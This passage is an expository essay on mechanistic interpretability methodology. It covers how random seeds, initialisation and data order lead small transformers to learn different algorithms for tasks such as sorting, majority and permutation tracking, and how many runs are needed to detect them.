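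If timing is the cause, some of the networks that appear to fail in a grid only need more training. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) reports that some modular addition runs converged thousands of epochs earlier than others under the same recipe. If training stops at 1,000 epochs, a network that would have succeeded at 1,500 is counted as a failure. Experimenters can reduce the problem by training every network until its accuracy stops improving, or by reporting the score at more than one checkpoint.

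In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), a study of how transformers learn from noisy inputs, networks either learned parity or failed completely early in training. When results split this way, one run per setting shows only one outcome and an average hides the split, so experimenters should report how many runs succeeded. To account for seeds when choosing hyperparameters, the study began with several hundred trials without noise and dropped only the ranges where models consistently failed.

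### How many of ten seeds succeed

In *What Transformers Learn When They Solve MAJORITY*, Elimadi (2026) reports success rates from a small study of the majority task, which is to decide whether a string contains more 1s than 0s. The networks had one attention head and no MLP. Elimadi trained them on 11-bit strings and tested them on 301-bit strings, with ten seeds for each condition.

The result depended heavily on the optimiser, the rule that converts errors into changes to the weights. With Adam and one-dimensional vectors, all ten seeds scored 100%. With plain stochastic gradient descent, networks of the same width performed at chance, and wider ones never exceeded about 95%. Width also mattered. With AdamW, a variant of Adam, every seed succeeded at widths up to 52, but three of the ten fell close to chance at width 512, and six failed at width 1,024.

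An experimenter who ran one seed at each of the two largest widths could easily have missed this. If the observed rates are accurate, both runs would have succeeded 28% of the time, and only the wider network would have succeeded 12% of the time, which would have suggested the opposite trend. The average accuracy at width 512 was 88.3%, but the failed networks were close to chance and the others did much better than the average.

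With only ten seeds, three failures are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the study does not establish that width 1,024 is worse than 512. The difference between no failures in narrow networks and six in the widest is much harder to attribute to chance.

The majority task also shows why neighbouring settings may be poor substitutes for repeated runs. Networks trained on odd-length strings averaged 95.5% accuracy on strings of 100 bits, while those trained on even-length strings averaged 70.9%. In a grid with one run per length, this difference would have looked like random variation. Elimadi traced it to ties, which can occur only in even-length strings and which the training data arbitrarily labelled 0. Without the ties, training on even lengths gave 95.8% accuracy. Accuracy was also 95.8% when Elimadi removed the ties but left the two labels unbalanced,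 so the imbalance did not cause the lower accuracy.

Whether different seeds learn the same mechanism can depend on a setting. In the one-dimensional networks, two numbers describe how strongly a token attends to tokens with the same value and to tokens with the other value. An earlier theoretical solution, constructed by hand, attended equally to every token, so the gap between the two numbers was zero. With ordinary attention, all ten trained networks had a gap of about 1.1, so training consistently found a different solution.

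Elimadi also tried "saturated" attention, which divides all the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. Only five of ten seeds learned the task from strings of odd length, and their gaps varied widely. One of the five successful networks had a gap of 0.09, close to the hand-built solution, so Elimadi's conclusion that training never recovers that solution seems too strong. A shorter version of the study on the forum LessWrong, *what transformers learn when they solve majority*, reports that more data made training more reliable, with about nine in ten seeds succeeding on 10,000 to 30,000 strings instead of 1,000.

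### Other solutions to the same tasks

Cabannes and colleagues report several alternatives to the standard iteration head, but they do not count how often each occurred. In some narrow networks, the second head attended only to even positions. The first head had copied each input to the next position, so position 4 held both x_3 and x_4. The second head could attend to position 4 to retrieve either one, which halved the number of positions the subtraction had to distinguish. A network that does this perfectly should score about 0.5 on peakiness, because the second head attends to the predicted position only when t is even. Peakiness alone would not distinguish it from a network that had learned the standard circuit for only half of its steps.

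The researchers trained a network with three layers and two heads per layer and found a similar circuit, with the computation spread across heads and layers. They could recognise it because they already knew what to look for. A score for any one head could easily miss such a circuit, so the iteration head may seem to form less often in larger networks even if those networks still use the same algorithm.

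One-layer networks provide stronger evidence of a different mechanism. On parity, a one-layer network learned to write every state correctly, but it cannot contain the iteration head because that circuit needs a second attention layer to use the result of the subtraction. The paper does not explain how the one-layer network works. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* shows that one attention layer can be enough when strings have a fixed length. The layer learns which positions to combine at each step, and a fixed function then computes their parity.

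At width 32, networks that answered parity directly, without chain of thought, were more accurate on strings of up to 32 bits than networks that wrote out the states. Cabannes and colleagues explain that adding up 32 bits is easier for a network of this size than subtracting positions. They also found that networks with very few dimensions for position did not learn the iteration head on parity.

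The paper lists its comparisons with one-layer networks and with direct answers as ablation studies. The researchers removed a layer or the written steps before training, rather than ablating a trained circuit, so the network could learn something else. The comparisons therefore show whether a network trained without the component can solve the task, but not whether a network trained with the component relies on it.

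Even a one-layer network can solve the same task in opposite ways. Odonnat and colleagues (2024) examined a network trained to add the first five numbers, and it attended to the 1s among them. In *Easing Optimization Paths* (2025), the same three researchers show a network that attended to the 0s instead. Either count gives the other because there are always five numbers. In the 2024 study, attention after training also resembled attention before it, which suggests that the random initial weights help to determine which version a network learns. Neither study reports how often each version appeared.

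### Choosing a task with fewer solutions

Experimenters can reduce the number of possible algorithms through their choice of task. Cabannes and colleagues chose XY + 1 modulo 11 because the order of the inputs matters, so a network can't solve it by counting, as it can parity. They found that networks learned this task faster than parity.

Order does not rule out every alternative, however. The input 2 turns a state s into 2s + 1, and a following 3 turns that into 3(2s + 1) + 1 = 6s + 4. A network could therefore summarise the two inputs as "multiply by 6 and add 4", summarise another pair in the same way, and combine the summaries. The same method of combining halves works for parity. The task also has a shortcut. An input of 0 always sets the state to 1, so a network that answers directly could ignore everything before the last 0. Both methods are less useful when the network has to write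 out every state, because the previous state is already available. The choice of task and the use of chain of thought therefore limit the alternatives together.

Order also doesn't limit how a network can fetch its inputs. The networks that attended only to even positions had learned XY + 1.

Cabannes and colleagues suggest that parity is slow to learn because its many solutions compete during training, pulling the weights in different directions. In the 2025 follow-up, Odonnat and colleagues found some support for the general idea: early updates sometimes strengthened attention to irrelevant tokens as well as useful ones. They also give a thought experiment in which the input contains the same string twice. A single update would strengthen the path from each copy to the answer, and the network would probably end up with duplicate circuits.

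But parity differs from XY + 1 modulo 11 in more than the importance of order. Parity has only two symbols, so a network that fetches the wrong input still writes the right state about half the time. With eleven symbols, this happens much less often, and the network gets a clearer signal that it has looked in the wrong place. Width and vocabulary size also affect what networks learn when they sort numbers, so the number of symbols is a plausible cause here. Four tasks would separate the two explanations:

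| | Order is irrelevant | Order matters |
|---|---|---|
| Two symbols | X + Y modulo 2 (parity) | XY + 1 modulo 2 |
| Eleven symbols | X + Y modulo 11 | XY + 1 modulo 11 |

Cabannes and colleagues compared only parity and XY + 1 modulo 11, which differ in both vocabulary size and the variety of solutions. Training networks on XY + 1 modulo 2, where an input of 1 flips the state and an input of 0 sets it to 1, would help show which difference makes parity slow to learn. Networks should learn this task faster than parity if the variety of solutions is the cause, and about as slowly if the small vocabulary is.

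### Transfer between tasks over 100 runs

Cabannes and colleagues did repeat their training runs for one experiment, averaging the results over 100 runs. They compared networks trained on parity from the start with networks first trained for 200 epochs on XY + 1 modulo 11. To shorten the runs, they used strings of at most 16 items and half as many strings of each length.

Networks trained only on parity took about 1,000 epochs to learn it. Networks trained first on XY + 1 had formed the iteration head after 200 epochs and then needed fewer than 30 epochs to learn parity, for a total of under 300. The second head's peakiness score indicates that they reused the circuit they already had.

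This is far better evidence of the effect of a training choice than the grid is. With 100 runs, an unlucky seed cannot explain a difference of this size. The experiment also changes the training data and shows which circuit the network then uses, so it supports the claim that earlier training influences how a network solves parity.

The average hides how the individual networks differed. Among networks trained only on parity, the peakiness score had a large standard deviation. Some networks may have learned the iteration head while others learned something else, or most may have learned a partial version. Counting the networks at each score would distinguish these possibilities, and patching each network would show which ones depended on the circuit.

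The experiment also lacks a comparison with pretraining that does not produce an iteration head. Any earlier task might help a network learn useful position vectors, or bring its weights to a scale at which parity is easier to learn. The researchers could have tested this by pretraining on a task whose answers depend only on the most recent token, for the same number of epochs. They could also have disrupted the second head's attention just before the switch to parity. If the networks then took about 1,000 epochs again, the iteration head would be the likely reason for the faster learning.

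## Varying the random seed: two sorting algorithms from one training recipe

An experimenter can separate chance from the effect of a run's settings by fixing every setting and changing only the seed. Gatmiry and colleagues did this for sorting, training 100 networks per condition in their main experiments. They also kept the training data in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. The difference in initial weights was enough to determine which of two algorithms a network learned.

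### Removing the second attention layer

In the standard version of the task, the input is a list of 16 different whole numbers between 1 and N, in random order, followed by a separator. The network must write the same numbers from smallest to largest. After writing 9, for example, it must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than 9. One attention layer can do this if the network is wide enough, but Gatmiry and colleagues used two, each with one head, and no position embeddings. They drew 4,096 new lists at each of 60,000 training steps, so a network almost never received the same list twice.

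The trained networks sorted lists of this length perfectly. Removing the first attention layer reduced accuracy to zero in all of them. With only the second layer removed, some networks still sorted every list, while the others sorted almost none. Gatmiry and colleagues call the networks that could still sort single-stage and the others two-stage.

Their measure exaggerates the contrast because it counts a list as correct only if all 16 numbers are right. A network that still got 75% of the individual numbers right would sort only about 1% of lists correctly if its errors were independent. But the single-stage networks lost no accuracy, and that result does not depend on the measure. The collapse of the two-stage networks is weaker evidence because it has the usual problems of zero ablation. Redirecting the layer's attention is a better test of what the layer does.

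### How the two algorithms work

In a single-stage network, the first head attends most strongly to the correct next number and less strongly to some slightly larger ones. About 3.6 numbers each receive more than 4% of its attention. The network still answers correctly when a wrong number gets the most attention. Gatmiry and colleagues therefore suggest that the head produces a shortlist and that the MLPs and the unembedding pick the answer from it.

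In a two-stage network, each of the two heads gives more than 4% of its attention to only about 1.5 numbers. The second head attends most to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first. How much each head contributes depends on the gap between the number just written and the next one.

Gatmiry and colleagues tested this in 23 two-stage networks trained on lists of 32 numbers between 1 and 512. They redirected a head's attention to a number of their choice and checked whether the network then wrote that number. For the first head, they changed only the path that bypasses the second attention layer. When the gap was 1, the success rate of each intervention varied widely between networks, and on about 20% of inputs redirecting either head alone changed the answer. At larger gaps, the second head determines the answer. When the gap reached 20, redirecting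 it almost always worked, while redirecting the first head almost never did.

The first head still appears to help at intermediate gaps by narrowing the range the second head has to search. Suppose the list is 30, 4, 12, 9 and the network has just written 9. If the first head attends to 30, the second layer can search only between 9 and 30, where it finds 12, so it does not have to rank every number in the vocabulary correctly.

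To test for such a hint, the researchers set the current number to 250 and forced the first head to attend to various larger numbers. The number the second head attended to most usually lay between 250 and the forced number. It rose as the forced number rose, then levelled off at around 300. This pattern broke down when the forced number was very close to 250. The results are good evidence that the first head influences what the second attends to. It is less certain whether the hint also explains how well these networks sort longer lists, because the researchers did not block it and measure accuracy on those lists.

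### Longer lists

Only the two-stage networks could sort lists much longer than those in training. Gatmiry and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the gaps change. When K different numbers come from a range of 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

(N + 1) / (K + 1).

With N = 256, the average gap is about 15 for a list of 16 numbers and about 2 for a list of 128. If the list contains all 256 numbers, every gap is 1.

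Single-stage networks fail on small gaps even in short lists. They sorted random lists of 16 numbers perfectly but could not sort 16 consecutive numbers. A random test at the training length would almost never reveal this, because the numbers are so rarely all consecutive. For networks trained on lists of 32, the researchers estimated that this happens in about one list in 10³⁹. Single-stage networks trained at that length got 89% of the numbers in such a list right, and those trained on lists of 64, where small gaps are common, got them all right. Much of the failure therefore depends on which gaps appeared in the training lists.

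The two-stage algorithm does not guarantee success either. With N = 256, every two-stage network trained on lists of 16 or more sorted the longest lists essentially perfectly, but none trained on shorter lists did.

### Steering with the initial weights

Each layer's weights start as random numbers with a chosen standard deviation, called the initialisation scale. With N = 128 and a scale of 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. All 100 did when the researchers raised the second layer's scale to 0.013, and none did when they raised the first layer's scale to 0.012 instead.

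This experiment changes training itself, and its effect is far too large to be chance, but the reason for the effect is less certain. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a layer with larger initial weights receives larger updates and so develops useful structure first. If the first layer learns to sort before the second becomes involved, the second has nothing left to learn. Consistent with this, the second head in single-stage networks almost never attends to the number the network is about to output. But this was observed in finished networks, so it doesn't directly test the proposed order of learning during training.

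Steering too strongly made some networks do worse on long lists. When the second layer started out much larger than the first, these networks still counted as two-stage but relied less on the first layer, so the classification did not reflect the change in mechanism.

The 26% figure also applies to only one recipe. When both layers' scales were changed together, very small scales gave about half of each kind, and very large ones gave almost only single-stage networks. In between, the share of each kind rose and fell irregularly. With a vocabulary of numbers up to 64, nearly all networks were single-stage, but with numbers up to 512, most were two-stage. Wider networks were more often single-stage. With numbers up to 256, every network of width 32 that learned the task was two-stage, and none of width 80 was. The two kinds were equally common at a width of about 61.

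Networks may use the second layer when the task is hard for their size. This would explain both trends, because a larger vocabulary makes neighbouring numbers harder to tell apart, while wider vectors make it easier. It does not obviously explain why the two-stage share rose and fell as the training lists got longer.

Networks with four layers produced more kinds of solution. The 50 seeds gave networks that needed two, three or four attention layers when all layers started at the same scale, and none that needed only one. When the researchers halved the initial scale of every layer after the first, 14 of the 50 networks needed only the first layer.

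### Finding the minimum and giving change

To test whether these results are specific to sorting, Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer design on two related tasks. In one, the network had to find the smallest of 16 numbers, which could now include repeats. Again, some networks needed the second attention layer and others did not, but this time the single-stage networks did better on longer lists.

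The two kinds fail on different inputs. Two-stage networks have trouble when many numbers are close to the minimum, which is rare in short lists and common in long ones. Single-stage networks have more trouble with repeats. One possible reason is the way attention adds up. Suppose the head gives the minimum a score of a₁ and gives each of n copies of the next smallest number a score of a₂. The minimum receives more attention than all the copies together only if

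a₁ − a₂ > log n.

With ten copies, the scores must differ by more than 2.3. The researchers hypothesize that a second layer may help with such fine distinctions.

"Two-stage" means that a network stops working without its second attention layer. Given the reversal, the label does not refer to a single algorithm with fixed strengths, and the layers may split the computation differently on different tasks.

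The other task was giving change greedily. The network receives a set of coin values and a target, repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that fits, and writes what remains each time. With coins of 7, 4 and 1 and a target of 12, it should write 5, 1, 0. After the second layer was removed, the networks' accuracies were spread over a range instead of falling into two tight groups. Networks that relied more on the second layer tended to perform better on larger sets of coins, but the relationship was weaker than in sorting. Any line dividing these networks into two classes would have been arbitrary. In such cases, the whole distribution is more informative than a count of networks in each class.

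The researchers looked for conditions that would produce both kinds of network. For minimum-finding, for instance, they tried several initialisation scales and chose one where the two kinds were about equally common. The experiments show that one recipe can produce both kinds, but not how often this happens across recipes in general.

### Differences among two-stage networks

When the gap was 1, most of the two-stage networks still output the correct next number without the second attention layer, but a minority did not.

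Gatmiry and colleagues found further differences among 40 networks, five for each of eight combinations of list length and vocabulary. In one analysis, they counted a network as two-stage if it sorted almost no lists after the removal, and 15 networks qualified. In another, they counted it if it got fewer than 90% of the individual numbers right, and 17 qualified. So even in sorting, the class of a few networks depends on the criterion used.

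In 13 of the 15, the second head worked almost exactly as before when it received only the output of the first MLP. The other two, both with numbers up to 1,024, used information from elsewhere in the residual stream, but other seeds with the same settings did not. The researchers then tested the 17 by removing the first MLP's direct contribution just before the network's final output. Twelve gave the same answer at least 91% of the time, and the other five only 2–47% of the time.

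At this level of detail, the description of the two-stage circuit fits about two-thirds of the networks, while the coarser description that sorting needs both attention layers fits all of them. The number of solutions a recipe has therefore depends partly on how detailed the researcher's descriptions are, so a paper that reports a count should state the test used to tell solutions apart.

### Why an average can describe no network

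An average over seeds can hide a split between successful and failed networks, as it did in the majority task. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used different seeds to train 200 networks of each size to add numbers and 250 of each size to count from one number to another. They then tested the networks on longer sequences than those in training. At many sizes the results formed two peaks, one of networks that failed and one of networks that did well.

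In the addition task, the most common result jumped from failure to success as the networks grew. The average rose more smoothly, and the share of networks with more than 20% accuracy mostly did too. An experimenter who trained one network of each size might see a sudden breakthrough or a steady improvement, depending on the seed.

In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks became wider because the share of networks that succeeded, meaning those with more than 50% accuracy, fell and then recovered. Average accuracy among the successful networks improved steadily. The overall average alone could therefore wrongly suggest that extra width made networks worse at counting. An experimenter who reports both the share of successful networks and their average accuracy can tell a recipe that works less often from one that produces weaker networks.

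Two peaks can also be an artefact of strict scoring. Zhao and colleagues at first counted an answer as correct only if every token was right, which can turn a small difference between networks into a gap between 0% and 100% accuracy. They therefore repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, taking the network's largest loss on any token in each test sequence and averaging these losses over all the sequences. The two peaks remained, although the failures in counting were more spread out.

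In a third task, the networks had to turn English statements into questions. The researchers tested them on sentences where moving the main verb's auxiliary (such as "does") gives a different result from moving the first auxiliary. The 80 three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy, while most of the 80 six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. An average can hide this difference. If 56 of the six-layer networks had scored 100% and the other 24 had scored 0%, their average would also have been 70%, although none of them would have behaved like a typical three-layer network.

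Zhao and colleagues measured the networks' accuracy but did not examine their internals. The two peaks in accuracy are a good reason to look for two mechanisms, but the networks within either peak could use several.

### Why behaviour does not identify a mechanism

At the training length, single-stage and two-stage sorters give the same answers on almost every random list. Longer lists separate them only in networks with one head per layer, where success indicates a two-stage solution. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained two-layer networks with two heads per layer, at a width where every network turned out to be single-stage. All of these could sort longer lists, so the same test would have misclassified them. In the four-layer experiment, networks that needed two, three or four attention layers all succeeded on longer lists, so success did not show how many layers a network needed.

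Unfamiliar inputs can also bring out a mechanism that a network doesn't use on familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained 270 networks to classify strings of brackets, with 15 runs for each combination of settings. The training strings fit two rules, proper nesting and equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. On new strings where the two rules disagree, one group of networks followed the nesting rule and another the counting rule. A third, smaller group classified strings by the first bracket alone. These networks can't have relied on that shortcut for familiar strings, because they scored at least 99% on them and the shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of those that should be rejected. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones.

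Networks that follow the same rule can also differ internally. Among networks with attention heads that tracked nesting, which usually followed the nesting rule, 81% had one type of head, 9% had another and 8% had both. This alone shows only a difference in attention patterns, but measuring accuracy would not have revealed it. Good test inputs can show that two networks differ, but if the networks agree on every test, the experimenter still has to intervene on both to find out whether they work the same way.

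### How many runs are enough

If a recipe produces the rarer algorithm with probability p, then n independent runs will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the sorting networks with equal initial scales, p is about 0.26, so five runs would miss the two-stage algorithm about 22% of the time (0.74⁵), and ten runs would miss it about 5% of the time. About 11% of the time, at least three of five runs would be two-stage, which would make the rarer algorithm look like the more common one.

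Researchers normally face the opposite problem. They have seen no exceptions and want to know how common exceptions could still be. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The upper limit on the true rate, at a confidence level of 1 − α, is

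1 − α^(1/n).

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The table applies both calculations to training runs.

| Runs | Chance of missing an algorithm used by 26% of runs | Upper limit on another algorithm's share if none appeared (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 45% |
| 10 | 5% | 26% |
| 30 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 3% |

In the steering experiment, none of 100 networks became two-stage when the first layer started out larger, but a true rate of up to 3% would be consistent with that. It takes 59 runs without an exception to rule out an alternative that appears in one run in 20, and 299 to rule out one that appears in one run in 100. These calculations assume that the experimenter's test would detect the other algorithm if it appeared.

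These limits affect the conclusion of a recent study. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained 48-layer networks to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 97. They used activation patching to measure each attention head's influence on the answer. The scores of the five most influential heads were similar across five runs, with standard deviations below 0.05, and the researchers concluded that the task leads networks towards a repeatable algorithm.

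This evidence is causal and comes from more than one network, which makes it stronger than much of the literature. But five consistent runs still leave room for a different algorithm in up to 45% of runs. Different algorithms might also produce similar scores, because the scores measure how much a head matters, not what it computes. In the sorting experiment, every network failed when its first attention layer was removed, so testing only that layer would not have distinguished the two algorithms.

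Earlier work cited by Gatmiry and colleagues also gives a specific reason to expect alternatives here. It found two algorithms for modular addition, "Clock" and "Pizza", and showed that the choice of architecture can determine which one a network learns. Training a 48-layer network hundreds of times would take a lot of compute, but Zhang and colleagues also trained a two-layer version. They could have repeated that training many more times and tested each network for both algorithms.

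Comparing two recipes takes even more runs, because the share of runs with a given outcome is uncertain for both. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, studied grokking in a transformer with only 11,856 parameters, also on modular arithmetic. In grokking, a network first fits its training examples and only later begins to answer new ones correctly. With ten runs, the share of successes has a margin of error of roughly 15 to 30 percentage points either way, so Ootani treats differences of less than about 30 points as noise.

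Three results from early runs in that study disappeared under better controls. Changing the number of processor threads seemed to alter how often networks succeeded, and training on a graphics processor seemed to prevent success. Both effects disappeared when Ootani compared many seeds under both conditions. The third result was an apparent limit on what the model could learn. All ten runs failed on one task, but the same model learned the task when it trained on 40% of the possible inputs instead of about 8%. Ootani attributes all three results to confounding by seed, but the third seems to be a different problem. Running more seeds with the same small training set would only have made the limit look firmer, so the experimenter had to change a setting to discover that it was not real.

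The thread experiment also shows that a seed does not fully determine a run. Changing from one thread to four alters only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds the sums. Yet 49 of 300 seeds switched between success and failure. The number of successes changed little, from 74 with one thread to 81 with four. Someone who repeats a study on different hardware may therefore find that particular seeds behave differently, but the share of successes should be about the same.

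### Reporting the runs that fail

Researchers often discard networks that never learn the task. This is reasonable if the question is how successful networks work, but readers need to know how many runs failed and how the researchers decided which ones to exclude. Suppose that, out of 100 runs, 60 learn the task with circuit C, 20 learn it another way and 20 fail. C then appears in 75% of the networks that solve the task, but in only 60% of all the networks the recipe produces. Researchers should count both the alternative solutions and the failures. The bracket network in which Sharma and colleagues found the lookup in the first layer counts as an alternative solution, because it learned the task with an unusual circuit.

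*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) lists every run. Oskin trained eight language models with the GPT-2 small architecture, which differed only in their initial weights and data order. Five trained properly, with perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7 (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). The three that did not had perplexities of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Oskin separated the two groups by quality alone, before calculating how easy each model was to interpret.

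That order mattered because the failed models looked easier to interpret. An experimenter who chose the model with the clearest internal structure would have chosen one that had failed to train properly. On a measure of how well a unit's weights predict which input tokens activate it most, every failed model scored higher (40.7% to 49.2%) than every successful one (33.6% to 38.4%). Oskin attributes this to the failed models having lost much of the variety in their internal representations, since less variety is easier to predict. In the early layers, they used about 30 to 46 independent directions, compared with 98 to 107 in the successful models.

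Failed networks are also useful for comparison. Ootani trained 42 networks on addition modulo 10, of which five generalised and 37 did not. Without the 37, the analysis could not have shown whether a feature of the five was related to their success. The networks that generalised had a more regular, repeating pattern in their outputs, though Ootani warns that this is partly true by definition, because the correct answers repeat. Another expected feature, a circular arrangement of the digits' embeddings, did not appear even in the networks that generalised.

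Excluding failures can also change the balance between algorithms. When Gatmiry and colleagues varied the width of their sorting networks, they left out those that never learned the task, because little can be learned by removing a layer from a network that can't sort. They calculated each algorithm's share from 70 successful networks at each width. They then continued training to 100,000 steps. No network switched from one algorithm to the other, but 16 of 775 lost the ability to sort, and 14 of those had a width of 32, where every successful network had been two-stage. Counting only the networks that could still sort at the end would therefore have excluded mostly two-stage ones.

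## Separating the sources of variation: two mechanisms for tracking permutations

In the sorting experiments, only the initial weights differed between runs of one recipe. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) did the reverse in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, changing only the order of the data between runs of language models that learned to compose permutations. They also compared architectures, model sizes and kinds of initialisation. To classify the trained models, they listed four algorithms that a model might learn and worked out what patching and probing should show for each.

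### Composing permutations

Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and a model reads four permutations:

1. Swap the first two objects.
2. Move the last object to the front.
3. Swap the last two objects.
4. Move the last object to the front.

Applying them one at a time gives ABC → BAC → CBA → CAB → BCA.

The model can also combine neighbouring permutations first. Permutations 1 and 2 together turn ABC into CBA, which swaps the first and last objects. Permutations 3 and 4 together turn ABC into BAC, which swaps the first two. Applying these combined permutations gives ABC → CBA → BCA, the same result.

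This works because composition is associative, meaning the grouping doesn't matter as long as the order stays the same. Combining the second pair doesn't require the result of the first, so a model can combine both pairs in the same layer. If each layer doubles the length of the combined stretches, 100 permutations take seven layers, compared with about 100 if the model applies one per layer.

Each permutation also has a parity, which is odd or even according to the number of two-object swaps needed to produce it. Permutations 1 and 3 take one swap each and are odd. Moving the last object to the front takes two swaps and is even. The whole sequence contains two odd permutations, so the final arrangement is even. Three of the six arrangements are even (ABC, BCA and CAB), so knowing the parity halves the number of possible answers. Parity is easier to compute than the arrangement, because a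 model only has to count the odd permutations and can ignore their order.

Li and colleagues used three objects in some experiments and five in others. Five objects can be arranged in 120 ways. Many other problems, such as evaluating logical expressions, can be translated into tracking permutations of five or more objects.

For each version, the researchers generated a million sequences of 100 permutations and used 90% of them for training. The model had to output the current arrangement at every position. It never read these outputs back, so it had to compute each arrangement within its layers, without the written steps that the iteration head uses. The standard model was Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers and had already learned to predict ordinary text.

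### Four algorithms and their signatures

The four candidate algorithms compute the arrangements at different speeds:

- The sequential algorithm applies one more permutation in each layer.
- The parallel algorithm finishes in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. With three objects, it can track parity and count rotations modulo 3, reversing the direction of the count when there is a swap. Computer scientists do not believe that any such shortcut exists for five objects.
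- The associative algorithm combines neighbouring stretches, which double in length with each layer.
- The parity-associative algorithm computes parity in the early layers and works out the rest of the answer associatively.

The table shows how many of the eight running arrangements each algorithm has computed at each depth when given eight permutations, assuming the parallel shortcut and the parity calculation each take one layer.

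| Algorithm | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Parallel | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Associative | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Parity-associative: parity | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Parity-associative: the rest | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Probes can test these predictions. Li and colleagues trained one probe per layer to predict the arrangement and another to predict its parity. If a model uses the parity-associative algorithm, the parity probe should reach 100% accuracy in an early layer, well before the arrangement probe does.

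Prefix patching tests the same predictions causally. The experimenter takes a "clean" sequence and makes a "corrupted" copy that differs only in its first permutation. Every permutation can be undone, so the two sequences always end in different arrangements. In the example above, changing the first permutation to "swap the last two objects" changes the final arrangement from BCA to ABC.

The experimenter then runs the model on the corrupted sequence and, at one layer, replaces the activations at the first few positions with those from the clean sequence. If the final answer still depends on the first permutation only through those positions, the answer returns to BCA. In the associative algorithm, the fourth position holds the product of the first four permutations after layer 2, and the last position retrieves it from there. The experimenter therefore has to restore four positions after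 layer 2 and all eight after layer 3. The numbers in the table are also the lengths of the prefixes that the experimenter has to restore.

Li and colleagues measured the effect with the normalised logit difference. It starts from the model's preference for the clean answer over the corrupted one:

LD = log p(clean answer) − log p(corrupted answer)

The score is the share of this preference that the patch restores:

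NLD = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If LD is 6 on the clean sequence and −6 on the corrupted one, a patch that raises it from −6 to 0 scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the preference.

The parity-associative algorithm should behave differently depending on whether the two sequences end in arrangements of the same parity. If they do, the prefix that needs restoring doubles in length with each layer. If they don't, the early layers have already put the wrong parity at the last position, and the experimenter can correct it only by restoring the whole sequence. Restoring a shorter prefix can fix everything except parity. The model may then favour a third arrangement, neither the clean answer nor the corrupted one, which would give a score of about 0.5. A model undecided between the clean and corrupted answers would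 also score about 0.5, so the researchers checked the predictions and found that they had the wrong parity.

The sequential, parallel and associative algorithms came from earlier work. Li and colleagues know of no earlier proposal of the parity-associative algorithm, so they may have devised it to explain results they already had. If so, its fit to some of the models is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

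### Two groups of models

Under patching, the trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative algorithm. Both groups appeared with three objects and with five, even when runs differed only in the order of the training data. Probing always put a model in the same group as patching.

No model matched the sequential or parallel algorithm. The sequential result is unsurprising, because a 12-layer model that applied one permutation per layer could handle only about a dozen of the 100. The absence of the parallel algorithm is more informative for three objects, where a shortcut exists that the models did not learn.

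Separating the patching results by parity gave further support. In associative models, the prefix that needed restoring grew the same way whether or not the parities matched. In parity-associative models, it grew that way only when they matched. When the parities differed, the pattern changed abruptly around layers 3 to 5, where these models appear to compute parity.

Attention maps also differed, with early heads in parity-associative models attending mainly to odd permutations. The researchers scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even. The highest scores were 90% with three objects and 84% with five, compared with 3% and 6% in associative models. They do not report removing these heads, so this evidence is correlational. If the heads supply parity, a model without them should still narrow the possible arrangements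 of three objects to one even and one odd, but be unable to choose between the two.

The groups also differed on sequences of new lengths. For each model, the researchers found the length at which accuracy fell below 98% for the arrangement and for its parity. The two lengths were equal in associative models, while parity-associative models predicted parity accurately on longer sequences than they did the arrangement. Associative models learned faster and generally handled longer sequences better.

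The signatures were consistent within a model. Patching scores varied little across 200 pairs of sequences, and the accuracy of ten probes trained on different subsets of the data had a standard deviation below 0.001. These checks show that the choice of inputs hardly affects a model's classification, but they don't measure how often training produces each kind of model.

Models within each group also differed. In the parity-associative models trained on three objects, the six arrangements formed a triangular prism in the model's activations. Even arrangements were at one end and odd ones at the other, and each long edge joined an even arrangement to an odd one. Every model examined had the prism, but the pairings varied from model to model. A linear probe could read parity from the final activations of some associative models but not others.

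### Architecture, initialisation and data order

To find out what determines the mechanism, Li and colleagues trained models of several sizes from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia. Some started from pretrained weights and others from random ones, and the researchers used up to 12 data orders. Model size had little effect. The other results were:

| Family | Pretrained | Random initial weights |
|---|---|---|
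| GPT-2 | About half associative, half parity-associative | About half associative, half parity-associative |
| Pythia | Mostly associative | Mostly parity-associative |

The effect of pretraining therefore depends on the architecture. Someone who tested only GPT-2 would conclude that pretraining makes no difference, and someone who tested only Pythia that it strongly favours the associative algorithm, but neither conclusion would hold for transformers in general.

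It is less clear which feature of the architecture matters. The two families differ in how they represent position, in whether attention and MLP layers run in sequence or in parallel, and in whether the embedding and unembedding share weights. Changing these features one at a time in randomly initialized networks would help identify the cause.

Twelve data orders are too few to measure these shares precisely. If six of 12 runs are associative, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 21% to 79%. Pooling the model sizes gives a more precise estimate if size has no effect on the share.

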